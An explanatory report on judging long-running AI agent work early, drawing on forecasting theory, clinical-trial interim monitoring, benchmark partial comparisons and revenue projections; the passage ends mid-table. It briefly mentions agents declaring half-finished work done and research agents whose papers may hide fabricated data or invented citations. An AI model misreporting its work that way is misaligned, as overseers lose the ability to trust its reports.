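# Judging long-horizon AI work before its outcomes are known

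## What an early reading is and what makes one reliable

People often have to judge work before its results are in, using a number they have now to estimate one that does not exist yet. Medicine and business have long dealt with this problem, and it now arises with AI agents, which may work on one task for hours, days or weeks. For example, a drug company may have enrolled half the patients its trial needs and found that so far more have recovered on the drug than on the placebo. The company wants to know whether the benefit will still be there when the last patient has finished treatment. Anthropic, an AI company, announced in May 2026 that its "run-rate revenue" had passed $47 billion. Companies typically calculate this figure by multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve (Willison, 2026), but an investor wants to know what Anthropic will really earn over the year. An AI agent repairing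 software may have taken 40 steps, out of an unknown total, and written code that passes six of the ten tests set for it. The software's owner wants to know whether the finished repair will work.

In this report, an agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to what it observes. The model alone is a fixed set of numerical weights. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, calls it an agent once it has tools and an environment in which to use them. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first step to last (papers also say trajectory or rollout). *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) describes a run as a chain of actions and observations, often 10 to more than 100 turns long, that ends in success or failure. It also points out that on many tasks the same agent, from the same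 starting point, sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. On such tasks, something that happens during the run settles the result, so the first 40 steps, for example, may carry information that the task description lacks. At step 40, though, no one knows how far along the run is, because it stops either when the agent takes an action that ends it or when the agent has used up its allowance of steps (*Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, 2026).

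The final outcome is the result one cares about, chosen in advance and measured once it can no longer change. Choosing it in advance keeps people from picking whichever measure came out best. On a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, a program scores the agent's work when the run stops, and that score is the outcome by definition. Outside benchmarks, the end of the run is often too soon to measure the outcome. For example, code can pass every test on Friday and fail its users a month later. Pilditch and colleagues warn that a research agent's finished paper may conceal fabricated data or invented citations. The outcome may also concern conduct, such as whether the agent always stayed within the limits its principals had set, which is part of what people mean by its alignment.

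An early reading is any measurement taken before the final outcome is known and used to judge that outcome. Examples include the recoveries in half a trial, six passing tests, an agent's stated confidence, and an expert's guess before the run begins. The score at the end of a run is also an early reading if the result that matters comes later.

### Why people do not simply wait

Waiting for final outcomes takes money and time. One pass of one model over SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software-repair tasks that involve images, can cost more than $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). A team tuning an agent repeats the run after each change to the prompt, the model or the surrounding software, and thirty passes at that price cost $66,000. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a research project that an agent carried out over about ten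 weeks, roughly 90% of which went to training models or queueing for computers. Evaluators can afford few repeats of expensive runs, as Pilditch and colleagues note, so even those who wait may have only a handful of final scores.

Another reason to judge a run early is that an agent that can delete files, spend money or send messages may do damage partway through that a verdict at the end cannot undo. Drug trials face a related problem, because once a drug plainly works, continuing the trial leaves some patients on the placebo. MedPath's *ICH releases draft E20 guideline on adaptive clinical trial designs* reported that the draft guideline from the ICH, a body that harmonises drug regulation across countries, counts stopping early on such grounds as an ethical advantage. Many trials therefore plan an interim analysis, which examines the accumulating data before the study is complete. The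 European Medicines Agency's page on the guideline, *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, covers changes to a trial that its designers specify beforehand and base on such an analysis.

Other decisions have to be made whether or not the outcome is known. A company has to choose a model to deploy this quarter, and by the time a slow evaluation of one model has finished, its successor may be on sale. Within a run, the deadlines are much closer together. As Hathidara (2026) frames it in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a person or program has to decide at each step whether to trust the agent's next action, hold it back or hand over to a human.

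Final outcomes can miss evidence about progress, how an agent fails and the shortcuts it takes, according to the abstract of *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML. Evaluators therefore have reasons to look at unfinished work even when they can wait for the outcome, but the harder question is how much to believe what they see.

### What a sound forecast looks like

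Call the final outcome Y, and let Y be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The best forecast of Y that anyone can make at time t is its expected value given what is known at that time:

M_t = E[Y | information at t]

With an outcome of this kind, M_t is the probability of success given everything observed so far. Hathidara uses the same quantity as the target for the confidence an agent should state at each step, and distinguishes it from the probability that the current step is correct. A run either reaches its goal or fails to, but a task usually has many valid routes, so it is often unclear what would make a single step correct.

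Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose somebody rates 100 runs, each at its halfway point, as 70% likely to succeed. If the ratings are calibrated, about 70 runs should succeed. If the runs are also independent, anything from 61 to 79 successes would be unsurprising, but 50 would be strong evidence that the ratings were too high. A single rating can't be checked this way, because a run rated 70% can fail even if the rating was right. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) observe in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that one forecast can be compared with only one outcome, so judging a forecaster requires a collection of forecasts.

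People revise their forecasts as a run goes on, and the revisions have to obey a rule:

E[M_(t+1) | information at t] = M_t

The expected future change of a sound forecast is zero. Today's forecast is the average of Y over the possibilities still open today, and tomorrow's will be the average over those still open tomorrow. Nobody knows today which possibilities those will be, but averaging tomorrow's forecasts over everything one might learn overnight gives today's forecast. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts* (Foster and Stine, 2021) uses this property as the standard for judging whether forecasts evolve as they should.

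In the earlier example of 100 runs rated 70%, some have gone well and some badly by the three-quarter mark, and the forecaster now rates 60 of them at 90% and the other 40 at 40%. Every rating has changed, but the average is still 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%. If runs rated 70% at the halfway point had instead repeatedly averaged 60% at the three-quarter mark, and the later ratings proved calibrated, the forecaster could have expected the drop. The halfway rating was therefore already too high and should have been 60%.

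Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the same law in terms of belief: the probability a person expects to assign after seeing the evidence must equal the probability they assign before seeing it. In his example of a witch trial, the accusers took a woman's flight as proof of her guilt and her staying as proof that the devil had detained her. A manager makes the same mistake by taking an agent's fast progress as a sign of skill when they would have taken slow progress as a sign of thoroughness. If either result would have raised the manager's confidence, that confidence should already have been higher, or one of the results should have lowered it.

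The rule constrains only the average change in a forecast, so a sound forecast can still rise most of the time. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent has a 96.5% chance of getting through each one, and any slip is fatal. The chance of success is 0.965 to the tenth power, or about 70%, at the start. It is nearly 73% after one good step and 96.5% after nine, and in most runs the forecast only rises. Each small rise exactly offsets the small chance of a drop to zero, so the steady climb doesn't mean the forecaster is updating too slowly, and someone who said 90% at the outset to get ahead of the trend would be wrong.

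The rule is not sufficient by itself either. A forecaster who answers 70% at every step of every run never revises anything, so the revisions average zero even if every run fails. Wilkinson and Ferro fix this by adding the actual outcome to the end of the sequence of updated forecasts. They prove that the forecasts are calibrated, in their sense, exactly when this extended sequence is a martingale.

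Even calibrated forecasts may be useless for the decision at hand. If 70% of all runs succeed, forecasting 70% for each one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help in choosing which to stop. It also matters how much of the uncertainty the early evidence has removed. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure the uncertainty of a belief p as p(1 − p) and its movement as the sum of its squared changes. They show that for a rational observer, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the belief that both will land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the belief rises to 50%. If the second is then tails, it drops to 0%, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Two heads also give 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the belief drops straight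 to 0%, for a movement of 1/16. The average over the four equally likely sequences is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

The same calculation applies to the 100 runs. At halfway, each has a 70% chance of success and an uncertainty of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The later split into ratings of 90% and 40% is an average squared movement of 0.06, so the third quarter of the run removes a bit more than a quarter of that uncertainty and leaves 0.15 for the last quarter. In other tasks, the uncertainty will fall at different points. If the outcome depends almost entirely on the final steps, even a perfect forecaster will still rate most runs at about 70% at the three-quarter mark, and an early reading will be weak even though no one has made a mistake.

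### From a partial score to a forecast

Six tests passed out of ten is a score, and it gives no reason to forecast a 60% chance of success. The four remaining tests may be the hard ones, or one small correction may be about to fix them all. Foster and Stine give the example of a five-point lead in basketball, which is weak grounds for forecasting a win early in the game but strong grounds near the end.

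Turning the score into a forecast requires data from finished runs. If 150 past runs of the same kind had six tests passing at step 40, and 45 of them went on to succeed, the forecast for a new run with that score is 30%, whatever fraction of the tests it has passed. The forecast is reliable only to the extent that the new run resembles the old ones, and a new model, harder tasks or a higher step limit could each make it unreliable. This method also needs more finished runs than people often have. If 4 of 12 comparable runs succeeded, the estimate is 33%, but the usual 95% interval is about 10% to 65%, which is too wide to settle most decisions about whether to continue a run.

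### How early readings fail

Chance alone produces some good early numbers, and anyone who looks repeatedly, or keeps only the best of many runs, will collect more of them than the quality of the work justifies. Rates can also change, so multiplying the latest month's revenue by twelve underestimates the coming year's revenue for a growing company and overestimates it for a shrinking one. An observer who stops a run at step 40, before it has succeeded, cannot tell a slow success from a failure. A stand-in measure, such as the number of tests passed, can diverge from the intended outcome, such as working software. A program trained to predict success may have learned something else that accompanied success in past runs, such as the number of steps taken, which Hathidara distinguishes from real foresight. The behaviour itself can also change, either because someone is measuring and rewarding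 it or because the run is long. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) notes that the text an agent carries along from earlier steps can degrade its later ones, to the point where it gives up a search too soon.

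## Repeated looks at accumulating results

Researchers running a clinical trial usually check early results with a significance test on the patients treated so far. The test computes Z, the observed difference between two treatments divided by its standard error (the typical size of a chance error). If the treatments are equally good, Z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers who test once, at the end, and treat any value outside that range as a real difference will be wrong in 5% of such trials. If they also test during the trial and stop at the first value outside the range, each additional test increases the probability of this error.

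Five equally spaced looks raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 14.2%, according to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lecture slides that credits the finding to a 1969 paper by Armitage, McPherson and Rowe. Five separate trials would produce at least one false positive 1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6% of the time. The rate is lower for five looks at one trial because the looks share patients. The correlation between the Z values at two looks is the square root of the ratio of the earlier sample size to the later one, so it is 0.71 between the first look and the second and 0.89 between the fourth and the fifth. As this overlap grows, each look adds less to the false-positive rate: 5 percentage points at the first look, then 3.3, 2.4, 1.9 and 1.6. The rate still keeps rising, to 19.3% with ten looks and 24.8% with twenty, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain.

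Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial that shows how this happens. Both treatments had a true success rate of 30%. After 143 patients per group, one treatment had 45 successes and the other 29, a gap of 11 percentage points with a p-value of 0.042 (the chance of a gap at least that large between equal treatments). At the end of the trial the lead was still 16 patients, but over the full sample that was a gap of only 4.5 points, with a p-value of 0.212. The gap shrank because both treatments had the same number of successes among the later patients, which diluted the early lead.

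### Stopping boundaries

To correct for repeated looks, investigators can use a group-sequential design. They decide beforehand how many times they will look at the data, and raise the thresholds above 1.96 so that the chance of a false positive over all the looks together is 5%. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses the same threshold at every look, which is 2.41 for five looks. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 design starts with a very high threshold and lowers it as data accumulate. For five looks, their threshold is 2.04/√t, where t is the share of the planned data already collected.

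Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, give the values for five equally spaced looks, along with those from a more flexible method of their own:

| Share of data | Pocock | O'Brien and Fleming | Error spending, Pocock style | Error spending, O'Brien–Fleming style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 2.44 | 4.90 |
| 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 2.43 | 3.35 |
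| 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.41 | 2.68 |
| 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.39 | 2.03 |

The older designs require a fixed number of looks, but the committees that monitor trials sometimes change their schedule. Lan and DeMets removed that requirement. Before the trial, the investigators choose a function that sets how much of the total permitted error, α, may be used by the time a share t of the data is in. At each look, they set the threshold so that the probability of a trial with no true effect crossing it for the first time equals the amount of error that has become available since the last look. The calculation uses only the looks made so far. By the halfway point, the Pocock-style function, α ln(1 + (e − 1)t), makes 62% of α available, while the O'Brien–Fleming style makes about 6% available.

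In an example from the University of Washington slides, a trial should run until 200 patients have died, and the committee happens to meet after 58 deaths and again after 110. The O'Brien–Fleming-style thresholds for Z are then 4.00 at the first meeting, 2.81 at the second and 1.97 at the end. The committee can choose when to meet, but the timing must not depend on the results. If it calls an extra meeting because the last Z was nearly high enough, the guarantee no longer holds.

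Strict early thresholds add very little to the sample size a trial needs. In an example from the slides, a trial needs 165 patients per group with a single final test, 168 with four O'Brien–Fleming-style looks, and 195 with four Pocock-style looks. Pocock's design needs more patients because its final threshold is so far above 1.96, and according to the slides, Pocock now recommends against the design.

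The choice of boundary can determine whether a result counts as significant. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, reanalysed a finished trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma as if the organisers had looked five times. At the first look, tumours had shrunk in 5 of 11 patients on one combination and 3 of 14 on the other. By the third look the rates were almost equal, at 47% and 45%. At the last they were 53% and 34%, which gives a Z of 2.06. That would be significant in a single test, but it is below Pocock's boundary of 2.41, and he described the result as "interesting but inconclusive". It is just above O'Brien and Fleming's final boundary of 2.04. Either boundary is sound if investigators choose it beforehand, but someone who chose between them after seeing the data could have had either answer. In Pocock's survey of cancer trials, 33 of 40 investigators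 had looked at interim results, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

### The chance of success from here

Investigators use a stopping boundary to decide whether the evidence is already strong enough to stop a trial. If it isn't, they want to know whether the trial still has a realistic chance of succeeding, which requires projecting the remaining data.

Suppose a trial will collect N results, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and n have arrived, so t = n/N. If S_n is their sum, the current Z is S_n/√n. Dividing the same sum by √N gives a quantity that is easier to project:

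B(t) = S_n/√N = Z_t√t

B works like a running score. Each new result adds to it, nothing already in it changes, and at the end of the trial B(1) equals the final Z. The results still to come are independent of those already in. Let θ be the average final Z that the true effect would produce. The remaining results will then add θ(1 − t) on average, with a variance of 1 − t, so the chance of finishing above 1.96 is

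CP = Φ([B(t) + θ(1 − t) − 1.96] / √(1 − t))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues (2025), in *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, derive this quantity, called conditional power, in the same way.

Take a trial at its halfway point with Z = 1. The running score is 1 × √0.5 = 0.71, so the second half has to add at least 1.25. Chance will make its contribution vary with a standard deviation of 0.71. Everything else depends on what one assumes about θ:

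- If the current trend continues, the second half should add another 0.71, and the chance of a significant end is 22%.
- If the effect is the one the designers hoped for, with θ = 2.8 (enough to give the trial 80% power, an 80% chance of success at the outset), the second half should add 1.40, and the chance is 58%.
- If the treatment does nothing, the second half should add nothing, and the chance is 4%.

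The observed data are the same in all three lines and do little to show which line is right. The estimate of θ at this point is B(t)/t = 1.41, with a standard error of 1.41, so no effect and the hoped-for effect are each about one standard error from the estimate.

The 22% figure assumes that θ is exactly 1.41. Predictive power averages conditional power over the possible values of θ, weighted by how plausible each is given the data. With a flat prior, which treats every effect size as equally plausible before the trial, θ now has a mean of 1.41 and a variance of 2. The second half still adds 0.71 on average, but the variance of its contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, and the chance of success becomes 29%. The chance rises because the current trend predicts failure, and the extra uncertainty makes failure less certain. If the trend predicted success, averaging would lower the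 chance of success.

Predictive power is the sound forecast M_t of the previous section if the prior is sensible. A flat prior often isn't, since most people who have watched drugs fail would put more weight on small effects. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues also describe a calculation that needs no assumption about θ. It gives the chance of an interim result this poor or worse in a trial that ends exactly at 1.96. In this example that chance is again 29%, because the formula is the same as the one for predictive power under a flat prior.

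The difference between these assumptions affected the course of a real trial, LUME-Lung 2, which tested the drug nintedanib, added to chemotherapy, in patients with lung cancer. In March 2011, after 48.5% of the planned events had occurred, conditional power under the current trend was 10%, below the trial's threshold of 20%, and the monitoring board recommended that the investigators stop enrolling. The final analysis in 2012 found a significant benefit (p = 0.0435). Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power under the design effect was 62% when the board made its decision. A second problem was that the board had only a proxy for the final measure. The interim analysis used the investigators' own judgement of whether a patient's cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used a central review.

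Using the current trend to decide whether to stop a trial systematically lowers the trial's power. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues consider a trial with 90% power whose investigators give up if conditional power under the current trend is below 20% at any of six looks. This rule reduces the trial's power to 69%. If the investigators calculate conditional power under the design effect instead, power stays at 87.5% or more however often they look. However, *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* reanalysed real trials and found that conditional power under the current trend exposes a useless treatment sooner, although it fluctuates hugely before 20% of the data are in. Whether it is worse to abandon an effective treatment or to keep testing a useless one depends on the trial. A reader can ask which assumption lies behind a conditional power figure, but often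 cannot find out. A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early for futility found 11 that reported a value for conditional power, of which two stated the assumption behind it.

Every projection combines measured data with an assumption. Recalculating the projection under several assumptions shows how much it depends on them. If the decision is the same at 22% and at 58%, the choice of assumption doesn't matter. If the decision changes, the useful evidence is whatever bears on the assumption, such as results from similar trials, and more argument about the interim data won't settle the question.

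### Exaggerated effects in trials stopped early

Stopping boundaries control how often people claim an effect that doesn't exist, but trials that stop early still tend to overestimate the effect. A trial crosses an early boundary only when its estimate is large, and chance is more likely to have inflated a large estimate.

Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, tried to measure how much stopping early exaggerates a treatment's benefit. They collected 91 trials that investigators had stopped early because the treatment seemed to work, and matched them with 424 trials that covered the same 63 questions but had not stopped early. Reviewers who could not see the results judged which trials were similar enough to compare. They compared relative risk, which is the rate of bad outcomes under treatment divided by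 the rate without it, so lower numbers mean more benefit. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials showed a 20% reduction in risk, for example, the stopped trials would typically show a 43% reduction. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials taken together showed no significant benefit. The gap was widest where the stopped trial had recorded fewer than 500 outcome events. Having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference to the gap after adjusting for the number of events.

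Critics replied that the comparison was biased because it sorted trials by their results. For example, suppose a treatment truly helps by 10 points, and each half of a trial shows either 0 or 20 points with equal probability. The investigators stop at halfway if they see 20. Half of all trials then stop and report 20. The rest show 0 in the first half and finish with an overall result of either 0 or 10, which is 5 on average. Stopped trials therefore overestimate the effect and completed trials underestimate it. The effect looks four times as large in the stopped trials, although the truth is 10 for both.

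Pooling all the trials removes the error. A completed trial has twice the data of a stopped one, so it should count double, and the weighted average is (1 × 20 + 2 × 5)/3 = 10. Schou and Marschner (2011), in *Biases in clinical trials with sequential monitoring*, reached the same conclusion from theory and simulation with standard stopping rules. Leaving out the stopped trials led to underestimates, and including every trial gave unbiased estimates. Bassler and colleagues also compared the stopped trials with all trials pooled, which is closer to the calculation here, and the ratio moved from 0.71 to 0.85.

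That is still an exaggeration, and the critics' argument does not correct it for anyone who has only the stopped trial's results. The argument also holds only if the other trials exist and people can read them. Bassler and colleagues cite evidence that trials with positive findings have nearly four times the odds of publication. Liu and Garrison (2022), in *Overestimation of benefit when clinical trials stop early*, note that an early success can discourage people from repeating the work.

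Liu and Garrison avoided the dispute about comparison groups by simulating a million trials with known drug effects. They assumed that half of all drugs have no effect and that very few have a large one. In the trials that crossed an O'Brien–Fleming boundary at halfway, the median observed reduction in risk was 55% and the median true reduction was 39%. The typical overestimate was 15 percentage points, compared with 5 points in trials of the same type that ran to completion and found a significant benefit, and 2 points in very large trials that stopped early. Selecting trials because they found a benefit therefore inflates estimates even without early stopping, and the number of events matters more than whether a trial stopped early. Fewer than 1% of the stopped trials had tested a harmful drug, so the direction of an early result was far more trustworthy than its size. When Liu and Garrison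 assumed that fewer drugs work, the overestimate grew to 24 points, which suggests that impressive early results should be discounted more in fields where most ideas fail.

Some early results hold up. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure for removing clots after a stroke. The trial crossed its stopping boundary after 174 of 690 planned patients, with an odds ratio of 2.24. The odds ratio was 2.28 once the results of all 221 patients already enrolled were in.

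### Intervals that allow a look after every result

Five planned looks suit a committee that meets twice a year, but not someone watching a live display who might stop at any moment. Under continuous monitoring, Z eventually crosses any constant threshold, however high, as Lan and DeMets point out. Someone monitoring this way therefore needs a threshold that keeps rising as the data grow.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each result, constructed so that with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. A person can therefore stop collecting results at any point, for any reason, and still rely on the latest interval. An ordinary 95% interval is only reliable in this way at a sample size chosen in advance.

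One way to construct it is to imagine a gambler betting against a hypothesis, such as that two agents are equally good. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on each result at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true, never staking more than they have. If the hypothesis is true, each bet leaves their expected fortune unchanged, so the fortune is a martingale, like the sound forecasts described earlier. The chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, since otherwise a gambler who quit on reaching $20 would have an expected fortune above $1. A fortune of $20 is therefore evidence against the hypothesis at the 5% level, whenever it occurs. To produce an interval, the gambler bets separately against every possible value of the difference between the agents, starting with $1 against each. The interval at any moment consists of the values against which they have never reached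 $20.

For roughly normal data with a known spread, a standard betting strategy keeps a value in the interval as long as the Z computed against that value satisfies

|Z_n| < √[(1 + m/n)(ln(1 + n/m) + 2 ln 20)]

where m is a constant fixed beforehand. With m = 12, the threshold is 3.25 after 25 results, 3.04 after 100 and 3.57 after 10,000.

Suppose two agents are working through 250 tasks in random order. After 100 tasks, agent A alone has solved 27, agent B alone has solved 11, and both have succeeded or both have failed on the other 62. A leads by 16 percentage points, with a standard error of 6 and a Z of 2.7. An ordinary confidence interval runs from about 4 to 28 points and excludes a tie, but the confidence sequence runs from −2 to 34 and includes one. A team that had committed to five looks with Pocock's boundary could stop here and declare A better, since 2.7 exceeds the threshold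 of 2.41. A team using O'Brien and Fleming's boundary, or one free to stop after any task, would have to continue.

### Comparing two agents on a half-finished benchmark

*ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) applies several of these ideas to AI agents. It describes a program that reads two agents' results on the same tasks and decides whether a partial comparison is ready to report. The user fixes the rules in advance, including how much better the new agent has to be. The program then returns one of four actions. "Promote" means that the new agent is better by the required amount, and "reject" means that it isn't. "Continue" means that more results are needed, and "abstain" means that the allotted tasks ran out before the evidence was strong enough.

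Before comparing scores, the program checks that the partial results include every group of tasks in the benchmark roughly in proportion to its size. A group might be the tasks from one code repository or one application. If a benchmark has 100 tasks in groups of 50, 30 and 20, a verdict after 20 tasks requires at least 10, 6 and 4 from those groups. The program then resamples the observed task-by-task differences many times. It promotes the new agent only if the agent's lead exceeds the required amount in the observed results and in at least 95% of the resamples. The rule for rejecting the agent mirrors this one.

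To test the method, Huang and Shen replayed finished evaluations as if someone had interrupted them, and compared each verdict with the one from the complete data. They called a share of the tasks sufficient if wrong promotions, wrong rejections and lapses in coverage each stayed at or below 5%, and if no more than 25% of comparisons remained undecided. The last condition matters because a rule that ruled only on lopsided pairs would almost never be wrong. When the question was simply which agent scores higher, the results were:

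| Benchmark | Kind of task | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | using everyday apps | 15% |
| OSWorld-Verified | controlling a desktop computer | 20% |
| tau-bench | conversations with users | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairing software | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | repairing software | more than 95% |

The tau-bench figure is based on only six pairs of agents. On the software benchmarks, wrong verdicts were rare and the main problem was undecided comparisons, apparently for different reasons on different benchmarks. After a quarter of SWE-bench Verified, or about 125 tasks, 94% of comparisons were undecided, although 54 of the 78 pairs of agents finished more than 10 points apart. Gaps that wide should often be visible by then, and loosening the 5% cutoff barely helped, so the cause is probably the coverage rule, which withholds every verdict until tasks from even the smallest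 repository have appeared.

On SWE-bench Lite, many agents are close. Of 276 pairs, 77 (28%) finished within 5 points of each other, and 27% of comparisons were still undecided after 95% of the tasks. Requiring a 10-point lead instead of any lead reduced the necessary share of tasks to 35%. A comparison can be undecided with 285 of 300 results in, even though the last 15 tasks can move the gap by only about 5 points, because the resampling treats the tasks as a sample from an unlimited supply. It tests whether the lead would hold up on more tasks of the same kind, which even the finished benchmark wouldn't settle for these pairs. That test is harder than predicting the final score, but more useful for a team choosing an agent for its own work.

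Each verdict in the replay comes from a single look at the results, after a share of the tasks that was fixed in advance. A team that ran the 5% check after every few tasks and stopped at the first favourable answer would have the same problem as the drug trial with five looks. Huang and Shen say live use would need a sequential test or a confidence sequence. They also average repeated runs of the same agent on the same task and treat the finished record as the truth, although other runs could have produced a different record.

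The order of the tasks can do more harm than any of this. A team may run the cheap tasks first to save money. Huang and Shen tried this on tau-bench, forcing a verdict after the cheapest quarter of the tasks, which accounted for about 12% of the cost. The partial results failed to show the difference in 4 of 5 comparisons where one agent was really more than 5 points better, including both where it was more than 10 points better.

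Cheap tasks tend to be short and easy, and easy tasks don't distinguish well between agents. Imagine a benchmark with 40 cheap tasks, of which both agents solve 90%, and 60 expensive ones, of which agent A solves 50% and agent B 30%. A is 12 points better overall, but the expected difference on the cheap tasks is zero. Running more cheap tasks would make the team more confident in the false conclusion that the agents are equally good. Stopping boundaries and confidence sequences don't prevent this error, because they assume that the remaining tasks resemble those already run. The coverage rule helps when the cheap tasks all belong to one group, but a team could satisfy it by running the cheapest tasks in each group and still get a distorted sample.

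If a team launches every task at once and checks after an hour, it will see results only from the tasks that finished fastest, even if nobody intended to select them. A safer procedure is to put the tasks in random order beforehand, pick a point in that order, and wait until every task up to that point has finished, ignoring any later ones that have already finished.

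## Projecting the current rate forward

Evaluators can shuffle a benchmark's tasks so that the unfinished ones resemble the finished ones, but they cannot shuffle the hours of a single run. An agent may do the easy part first, spend hours on groundwork before anything works, or go wrong near the end. The simplest forecast ignores all of this. A run-rate projection divides the progress so far by the time so far and assumes that the rate will stay the same:

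projected progress at time T = (progress so far / time so far) × T

The same assumption gives a finishing time, which is the time so far multiplied by the total work and divided by the work done.

### Revenue and cost

Anthropic's run-rate revenue is a projection of this kind. According to a person familiar with the matter, cited by Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews and quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic takes the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by usage, multiplies them by 13, and adds twelve times its monthly subscription income. The usage part is therefore the equivalent of 364 days of sales, almost exactly a year. Multiplying a calendar month's sales by twelve would give the equivalent of 336 days in February and 372 in March. Using a fixed 28-day period avoids this variation, but the projection still assumes that sales stay constant.

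Anthropic's sales grew quickly. Company statements collected by Willison put the run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and above $30 billion by early April 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, nearly twice what the run rate at the end of 2025 had implied for a whole year.

An obvious repair is to project the growth as well, but then someone has to choose which kind of growth to hold constant. Third-quarter revenue was 45% above the previous quarter's, which must have been about $11.6 billion. From those two figures, revenue for 2027 would be:

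- $67 billion if each quarter brings in the same amount as the last one
- $140 billion if each quarter adds the same $5.2 billion
- $268 billion if each quarter grows by the same 45%

Cape Fear Advisors (2026) had the same difficulty in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investment newsletter that used more of the company's history. Carrying the third quarter's slowdown forward gave about $82 billion for the next year, while the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the company's filing gave about $193 billion. Cape Fear Advisors concluded that six quarters of history was too little to tell which was right. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that usage dips seasonally in the third quarter. If so, the slowdown is partly seasonal, and a projection from that quarter alone would be too low.

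Project managers apply the same reasoning to cost. In earned value management, a method for tracking large projects, the "earned value" is what the completed work should have cost under the plan. Dividing it by actual spending gives the cost efficiency to date, and the projected final cost is

cost at completion = total budget / cost efficiency to date

Suppose a team budgets $200 for an agent to convert a large program to a new language. The agent has spent $60 on work that the plan priced at $40, so its efficiency is 0.67, and the projected total is $300 if that efficiency continues. If the overspending came from a one-off problem, such as a broken test environment that the team has since fixed, the remaining work should cost the planned $160 and the total will be $220. The accounts are identical in both cases, so the team has to find out why the agent overspent.

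How soon the cost efficiency index stabilizes seems to depend on the kind of project. Christensen and Heise (1993) found that the index rarely moved by more than 10% once an American defence contract was a fifth complete. Henderson and Zwikael (2008) found that it often stabilized only late in the work on projects in Israel, Hong Kong and Britain. A manager who wants to rely on the formula therefore needs to check it against finished projects of the same kind.

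### When the easy work comes first

Suppose an agent has to make a program pass 100 tests, and after two hours it passes 40. At 20 tests an hour, it will finish at hour 5. But easy tests tend to fall first, so suppose instead that the rate is proportional to the number of tests still failing. The agent left 60 of the 100 tests failing after its first two hours, so it will leave 60% of those after the next two, which is 36, and then about 22. In general,

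tests passed at hour t = 100 × (1 − e^(−kt)), with k = −ln(0.6)/2 ≈ 0.255

| Hour | Constant rate | Rate proportional to what remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 23 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 54 |
| 5 | 100 | 72 |
| 9 | finished | 90 |
| 18 | finished | 99 |

Under the second assumption, going from 90 to 99 tests takes as long as going from 0 to 90. The two curves are set to agree at hour 2, and at hour 1 they differ by less than three tests, a gap that a couple of lucky fixes could explain. The record up to hour 2 therefore hardly helps in choosing between a finish at hour 5 and one after hour 18. By hour 4 the gap is 16 tests, so the observer would learn much more by waiting two more hours than by studying the first two closely.

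A straight-line projection can also be too pessimistic. If the agent spent its first 90 minutes reading the code and passed all 40 tests in the last half hour, its current rate is 80 tests an hour, four times its average.

The last stretch of much software work seems to be the hard part. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, which covers a benchmark of 30 programming tasks, lists results from November 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its runs got 80.9% of the way to a complete solution on average but passed only 40% of the tasks. If every passing run counts as 100% complete, the failed runs got about 68% of the way. These figures don't include timings, so we can't tell from them whether the agents slowed down or stopped. They may have stopped, because *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, lists declaring a half-finished job done among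 the typical failures of agents, and projecting earlier progress forward would not predict that.

### Using the growth of finished cases

Each year, insurers must decide how much money to hold for that year's accidents, even though claims will keep arriving and growing for years. Actuaries forecast the total from partial figures using the chain-ladder method, which projects growth from the pattern in older claims. If claims from earlier years typically grew by half in their second year, the actuary assumes that this year's will too.

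The method also applies directly to agents. Here are the number of tests passed, out of 100, at each age for four runs on similar tasks. Run C has reached hour 4, and run D has reached hour 2.

| Run | Hour 2 | Hour 4 | Hour 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
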